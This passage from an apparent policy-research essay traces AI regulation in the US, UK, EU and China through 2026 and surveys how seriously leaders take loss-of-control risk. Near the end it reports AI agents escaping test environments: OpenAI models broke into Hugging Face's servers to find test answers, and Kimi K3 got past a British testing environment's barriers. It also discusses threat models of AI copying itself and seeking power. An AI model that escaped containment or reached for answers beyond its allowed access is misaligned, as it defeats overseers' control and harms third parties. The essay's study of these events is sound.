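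Accounts differ on how much the final order changed from the draft. Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, found the two virtually identical in substance. Morrison Foerster (2025) note that opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, had delayed the order, and that the final version placed new limits on the law Sacks was to draft, which could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the government's own use of AI. Both are right, because the final order kept the lawsuits and financial threats but narrowed the request to Congress. It also replaced the draft's attack on SB 53 with a complaint about a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

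Google, Meta and OpenAI had all asked for a single national standard, as Sacks wanted, and a Republican president could have favoured one without Andreessen's influence. But the draft's particular hostility to concerns about catastrophic risk seems to have come from the accelerationists.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step under the order, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that legal experts thought the order was unlikely to survive in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Byron Donalds, the Republican favourite for governor of Florida, has said he disagrees with Trump about overriding the states.

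The decision therefore returned to Congress. Trump published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of a Great American AI Act. In its main bargain, the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In return, frontier developers would face disclosure rules like those in California and New York and would have to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet.

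Safety groups split over the bill. Some thought the audits justified accepting its limits on states, and that there was no time to wait for a friendlier Congress. Others, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed it because it would stop states from tightening their own rules. Part of a movement that had spent years trying to get its proposals into federal law was now lobbying against a bill that contained some of them. The bill was still before Congress in August, when Tech Policy Press discussed it as a possible answer to the secrecy of Trump's next order.

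### The 2026 order on frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Some officials began talking publicly about an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Trump made a last-minute decision in May to withdraw an order on testing such models, then signed a revised one on 2 June.

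Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

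According to Transformer, three senior officials revived the executive order: Bessent, Wiles, who is Trump's chief of staff, and Cairncross, who heads the White House's cybersecurity office. None of them came from the safety-focused communities. Sacks had led the attempt to kill the order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The main difference, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), was the cut from 90 days to 30, so Sacks and the companies failed to stop the order but got the period shortened by two months.

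Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in Trump's White House, saw a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration. This is true if "safety" means caution about powerful models. The order covers only what a model could do to computer systems, a focus better explained by Mythos than by Bostrom's ideas, and contains nothing about alignment, loss of control or extinction.

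Safety groups had influenced the tools for inspecting models more than the decision to use them. The British taskforce and Biden's order had both used pre-release testing, capability thresholds and the term "frontier" for models above those thresholds. Just Security calls "frontier" jargon with a "sketchy origin story". Trump's officials therefore already had a way to inspect a model when they suddenly needed one. Trump's order leaves a gap that matters for alignment risk. Dave Kasten, another policy analyst, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it, and an uncontrollable model could do its damage in that month.

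The voluntary system soon became less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The public lost access to Fable 5, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a chaotic ban on foreigners using it. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July officials approved a wider launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order had really set up an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a law behind it, but companies have so far preferred to cooperate.

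The order remains in force. Officials completed the detailed framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they had still not published it in mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. In September, Vice President Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

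### Comparing the movements' influence

The table rates the case that a movement changed each decision.

| Decision | Proposed by | Framing in the text | Main rival explanation | Case for influence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce and summit, 2023 | Sunak's government | Safety | British ambition | Safety groups: strong for the taskforce, moderate for the summit | Institute renamed, no statutory powers |
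| EU systemic-risk rules | EU governments and Parliament | Safety, mixed with rights | ChatGPT | Safety groups: moderate | In force |
| Biden's order, 2023 | White House staff | Safety in the reporting rule, civil rights elsewhere | ChatGPT and company promises | Safety groups: moderate, for the reporting rule | Revoked |
| Repeal of Biden's order, 2025 | Trump | American dominance | Change of party | Accelerationists: weak | Stands |
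| SB 1047, 2024 | Wiener and three sponsors | Safety | California's habit of regulating technology | Safety groups: strong | Vetoed |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Newsom | Evidence and innovation | Large companies and Pelosi | Accelerationists: moderate | Stands |
| SB 53, 2025 | Wiener and three sponsors | Safety through disclosure | Companies' existing promises | Safety groups: strong | In force |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Bores and Gounardes | Safety through disclosure | California's example | Safety groups: fairly strong | Signed, effective January 2027 |
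| Order against state laws, 2025 | Trump's advisers, including Sacks | The race with China | Large companies' wish for one rulebook | Accelerationists: fairly strong | In force, but cannot cancel state laws |
| Frontier-model order, 2026 | Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross | Cybersecurity | Mythos | Safety groups: weak. Accelerationists: moderate, for the shorter review | In force, framework unpublished |

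A common summary, that safety-focused groups supplied bill text and institutions, fits California and Britain. In Britain, people from those groups advised a government body and worked with it from its first months. The summary is much less true of the European Union, where the groups argued for a category that officials and legislators then wrote, and hardly true of the 2026 order. Safety advocates also didn't always push for stricter rules. Anthropic weakened SB 1047 before supporting it, and several groups fought a federal bill that contained the audits SB 1047 would have required.

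Accelerationist investors are known for blocking or narrowing rules. They contributed to the veto in 2024, and Sacks's side got a 90-day period cut to 30 in 2026. But they also lost often. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws almost unanimously, California and New York passed disclosure laws over industry objections, and the administration they had helped elect ended up deciding when OpenAI could release a model. The order against state laws shows that they could also write policy of their own when one of them held office. Larger companies backed many of their apparent victories, and those companies would have lobbied in Sacramento and Washington even if e/acc had never existed.

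Singularity University and Abundance360 left almost no trace in these ten decisions. None of the texts mentions a singularity or relies on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and there is no record of either institution sponsoring a bill. The people they taught may still have influenced some of the outcomes. The 2003 clause on superhuman AI is the closest Kurzweil's ideas came to American law, and it predates both institutions.

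## How seriously leaders take alignment risk

A law is a poor guide to what the people who passed it believe. A governor may sign a safety bill because it is popular, and a president who calls the danger a hoax may still hold back a model that is good at hacking. Surveys, experiments and choices that require leaders to give something up are better evidence. Surprisingly little of this evidence exists, and much of it measures worry about AI in general. An official can have that worry without considering that an AI's makers might be unable to correct it.

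### What the surveys asked

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships before and after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023, YouGov polled British members of Parliament for Appraise's *MP survey 2023*, and the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld polled chief executives at a summit he runs. The best recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), covers people who work on American national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues carried it out for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about alignment risk.

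| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | 524 US local officials in 2022, 504 in 2023 | Overall effect of AI up to 2100 | 35% negative in 2022, 55% in 2023 |
| Hatz and colleagues | The same | Whether government should regulate AI | 56% yes in 2022, 74% in 2023 |
| Appraise | British MPs, June 2023 | Feelings about AI, and understanding of its implications | 44% optimistic, 23% felt they understood |
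| Sonnenfeld | 119 chief executives, June 2023 | Whether AI could destroy humanity | 42% said it could within five or ten years |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security practitioners, 30 April to 15 July 2026 | Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The same | Chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 40% of respondents put it at 5% or more |

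The local officials were mostly thinking of dangers other than misalignment. Of those surveyed, 83 per cent expected more surveillance by 2050 and 69 per cent expected more misinformation, and either would be reason enough to call AI's long-run effect negative. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

Sonnenfeld's poll covered the end of humanity, but the executives' answers look shallow. On one question, 58 per cent said that AI would never be able to destroy humanity and that they were not worried. On another, 58 per cent said that people were not overstating the potential for catastrophe. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 16 per cent of them thought both that the catastrophe could never happen and that people were not exaggerating it.

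The national security practitioners had thought about the subject much more. Of the 111, 87 per cent worked or had worked in government, and 93 per cent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Their median guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. Their median estimate of the chance of losing control of AI was 33 per cent, with the middle half of estimates running from 15 to 75 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at one in ten or higher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results, misreported the median as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape control.

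The typical respondent thought that AI was fairly likely to slip out of human control within ten years but unlikely to cause a catastrophe by 2050, which does not fit Bostrom's picture of what happens when people lose control. The institute defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least 10 million people, and 60 per cent of respondents put the chance of one by 2050 below 5 per cent. Many may have imagined a loss of control that people could reverse, or one that involved no hostile machine, since 39 per cent were specifically concerned about people gradually handing decisions to AI. Respondents ranked adversaries' misuse of AI as the greatest threat to national security, and 72 per cent placed it in their top three.

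Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that 61 per cent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That includes everyone who gave the same figure twice, so the share who put the risk above that level may be smaller. Practitioners willing to answer more than 70 questions about advanced AI are likely to be more interested in it than their colleagues. Even so, a sizeable group of experienced officials now takes loss of control seriously. No comparable survey of members of Congress or their staff appears to exist.

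### Why counting words does not help

Researchers could track leaders' beliefs by counting how often they use certain words. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, about 21 per cent more than in 2023. But that total doesn't separate speeches about extinction from speeches about everyday uses of AI, such as marking homework, and nobody appears to keep a similar count for "AGI", "superintelligence" or "loss of control".

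In the United States, it is now too late to start measuring leaders' concern by counting mentions of "super intelligence" in official documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes Trump's order renaming AI. A researcher searching federal documents for the term would find a sudden rise in mentions caused by the renaming, not by growing concern. Foreign governments' statements may also mislead. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to the new term, a diplomatic courtesy that a word count would include as a mention of superintelligence.

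### Whether arguments change minds

Critics of the safety-focused communities often argue that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, another saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

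The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few odd results would turn up by chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

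The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction does not push out readers' other worries, but much weaker evidence about governments. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, whereas a committee chair who spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as though it were human, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

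Persuasion may also work differently on officials. The participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas a senator hears the argument repeatedly over months, from staff she trusts and lobbyists who want her to reject it. Changing her forecast also may not change her vote. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic officials expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what government should do.

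The nearest thing to a persuasion test on an elite group used AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned each expert one of four passages: a sober explanation of alignment risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about technology in general, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article on AI that avoided AGI. It also found that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point about machines protecting themselves whatever their goal, and that the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments could cause worry, or worried people could go looking for arguments. Random assignment can separate these two explanations, but nobody seems to have tried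 it on legislators' staff.

### What company leaders say and what they give up

The heads of AI companies have described the danger in public for more than a decade, usually without losing anything by it. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders went further. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted all the leading laboratories to accept limits on their models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

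*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. They argued that solving alignment would not be enough, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits OpenAI called for could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

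Altman told Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. In 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked for special oversight of systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", but justified building superintelligence despite the risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Saying they would rather never build superintelligence is a change in their stated position.

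Their proposal needs a way to measure how capable a model is, and Pachocki suggested perplexity. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain it remains. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as somebody choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

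loss = ln(perplexity)

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures from tests on private computer code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. AI gained most of its new abilities since 2022 within that small change, so a limit based on loss would have to be extremely precise.

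Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. He pointed out that the laboratories' scores are not comparable because each laboratory tests on its own code. He also objected that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model earns rewards for good results, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". For example, a limit based on perplexity would have treated two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals because they have nearly the same loss, about 0.904. But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 improved after pretraining.

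Kaplan's objections are strong, and his post also discussed outside evaluators working inside laboratories, which neither of OpenAI's essays mentioned. But neither company gives anything up by arguing about how to measure a limit. OpenAI would have to give something up only if its rivals accepted its proposal.

OpenAI's reported pause in September is better evidence of conviction. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had stopped training and evaluating its top models for a time, "at a real competitive cost". If so, it gave up something valuable because of the danger. However, nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how long the pause lasted or how much it set the company back. The pause also came soon after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's servers, so a firm worried only about lawsuits might have done the same.

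Brockman and his wife were also among the largest donors to Leading the Future's campaign against stricter AI laws, which makes it harder to tell how seriously he takes the risk. He may sincerely fear superintelligence but trust companies more than legislators to contain it, in which case his donations reflect his opinion of state regulators and are weak evidence of how much he fears AI. Resigning in protest, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, is stronger evidence of concern, because employees who resign give up pay and influence whether or not anyone else does.

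### China as a test

Western safety groups could pay for congressional fellows and think-tank reports in Washington, but they never had such channels in Beijing. If Chinese officials still came to fear losing control of AI, the belief could spread without those fellowships and reports.

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such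 an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, at the end of a list of dangers that includes forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gave far more space to poor countries' lack of computing power and to unilateral export controls. The essay says that AI must stay under human control but does not ask anybody to slow down. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. jacquesthibs adds that the essay may express only the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. But the sentence was not a slip, since *Qiushi*'s website republished that part of the essay eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance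 Face?* (2026).

In 2024, Chinese regulators wrote down the concern that AI could escape human control, so it cannot have originated in AI systems' behaviour in 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a safety framework of September 2024, drawn up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. A longer version in September 2025 added a sudden leap in intelligence before these steps. Apart from self-awareness, this sequence is very close to Bostrom's argument.

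The idea most likely reached the framework through Chinese scientists. In March 2024 several of them, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Yoshua Bengio and other foreign researchers in Beijing as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Together they proposed "red lines" that no AI should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and seeking power. The framework appeared six months later. No public record shows who drafted the passage, so the evidence for the link is the timing and the similar wording. If the link is real, the Western and Chinese explanations overlap, because people from the Western safety communities helped to organise the meetings.

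The incidents of 2026 then made the subject urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. They got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they had inferred that material from the test might be there. *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, compared them to an exam candidate who searches the teacher's office for the answers, and explained their behaviour with Bostrom's paperclip example. It cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, given at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control entirely, and reported the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines.

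So a Chinese writer was responding to the incident with an explanation taken from Western authors. More Western warnings followed that autumn. Cowhig (2026), in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a *Global Times* report on the Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity before the end of this decade. The same week, Guancha's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm* (2026) described at length for Chinese readers an essay in which Pachocki admitted that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and align such systems. Chinese models misbehaved as well. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British government testing environment. Regulators in 2024 had written about what a future AI might do, but by November 2026 *Qiushi* was describing signs that were already visible.

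Beijing also had political reasons to publicise the danger. Zhong Yan blamed the Hugging Face break-in partly on America's light regulation, and Qing Yuan used the whole list of dangers to argue for global institutions in which China would have a large role. Yet the 2024 framework came before those opportunities, and officials have included the concern in guidance for their own companies. In May 2026 regulators told Chinese developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

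The safety movement's proposed remedy, slower development, did not catch on in Beijing. The *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic, and the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would explain why they still treat self-improvement as an ordinary engineering goal. China is therefore good evidence that the movement's ideas could spread without its American institutions, but poor evidence that those ideas change what companies build.

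### Incidents and advocacy in America and Britain

American officials heard warnings from advocates and watched AI improve at the same time, so the two influences are hard to separate. Hatz and colleagues ran their second survey in May and June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. The extinction statement appeared during those weeks. Support for regulation had risen by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, and the researchers cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT. The larger rise among Republicans fits a shock that everybody saw slightly better than it fits the work of safety groups, whose members mostly lean left, but Republicans also started much lower and had more room to rise.

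The national security survey has a similar problem. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili saying that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face incident. Many respondents said they had changed their predictions in the preceding months, and Tkeshelashvili is sure that the later incidents would have affected the results. But people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and there is no earlier survey to compare it with. If the institute asked the same people the same questions now, the change in their answers would give a rough estimate of how the summer's agent escapes affected expert opinion.

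The effect of advocacy is easier to see in British politics. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, started with no contacts in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on a forum for effective altruists, reports that about three of its staff lobbied British parliamentarians during 2025 and early 2026. They briefed members one at a time and asked them to sign a statement, and more than 100 had signed by December 2025. The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed amending a cybersecurity bill, using text that ControlAI had helped to draft.

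Persistent lobbying by a handful of people explains better than new AI capabilities why this happened in London and not in most other capitals, since legislators everywhere could see the same AI systems. The lobbyists may have found a receptive audience, because Britain had already hosted the Bletchley summit and set up a government institute that studies loss of control. Members also adapted the argument to their own politics. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one supporter of a ban who warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urged colleagues to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

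Ministers have been more guarded. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026), the junior minister responsible for AI, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts", but did not say whether he took it seriously himself. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, told them that experts disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk. A parliamentarian can sign a statement because of a single meeting, so only a vote against her own party's leaders would show how firmly she believes it.

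Incidents do not convince every leader of the risk either. Trump knew about the summer's break-ins when he told reporters on 26 September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His stated reason was the country's lead over China. Eight weeks later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He may have become more worried, or he may have wanted an agreement to announce after the summit.

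The records of people who met the argument early help show what each influence did. White House officials studied the intelligence explosion in 2016 and decided it should hardly affect policy. Their successors began inspecting models ten years later, after Mythos. Altman was publicly repeating Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by early 2015. He then spent more than a decade trying to build such AI, and OpenAI paused its top models only after some of them had got out.
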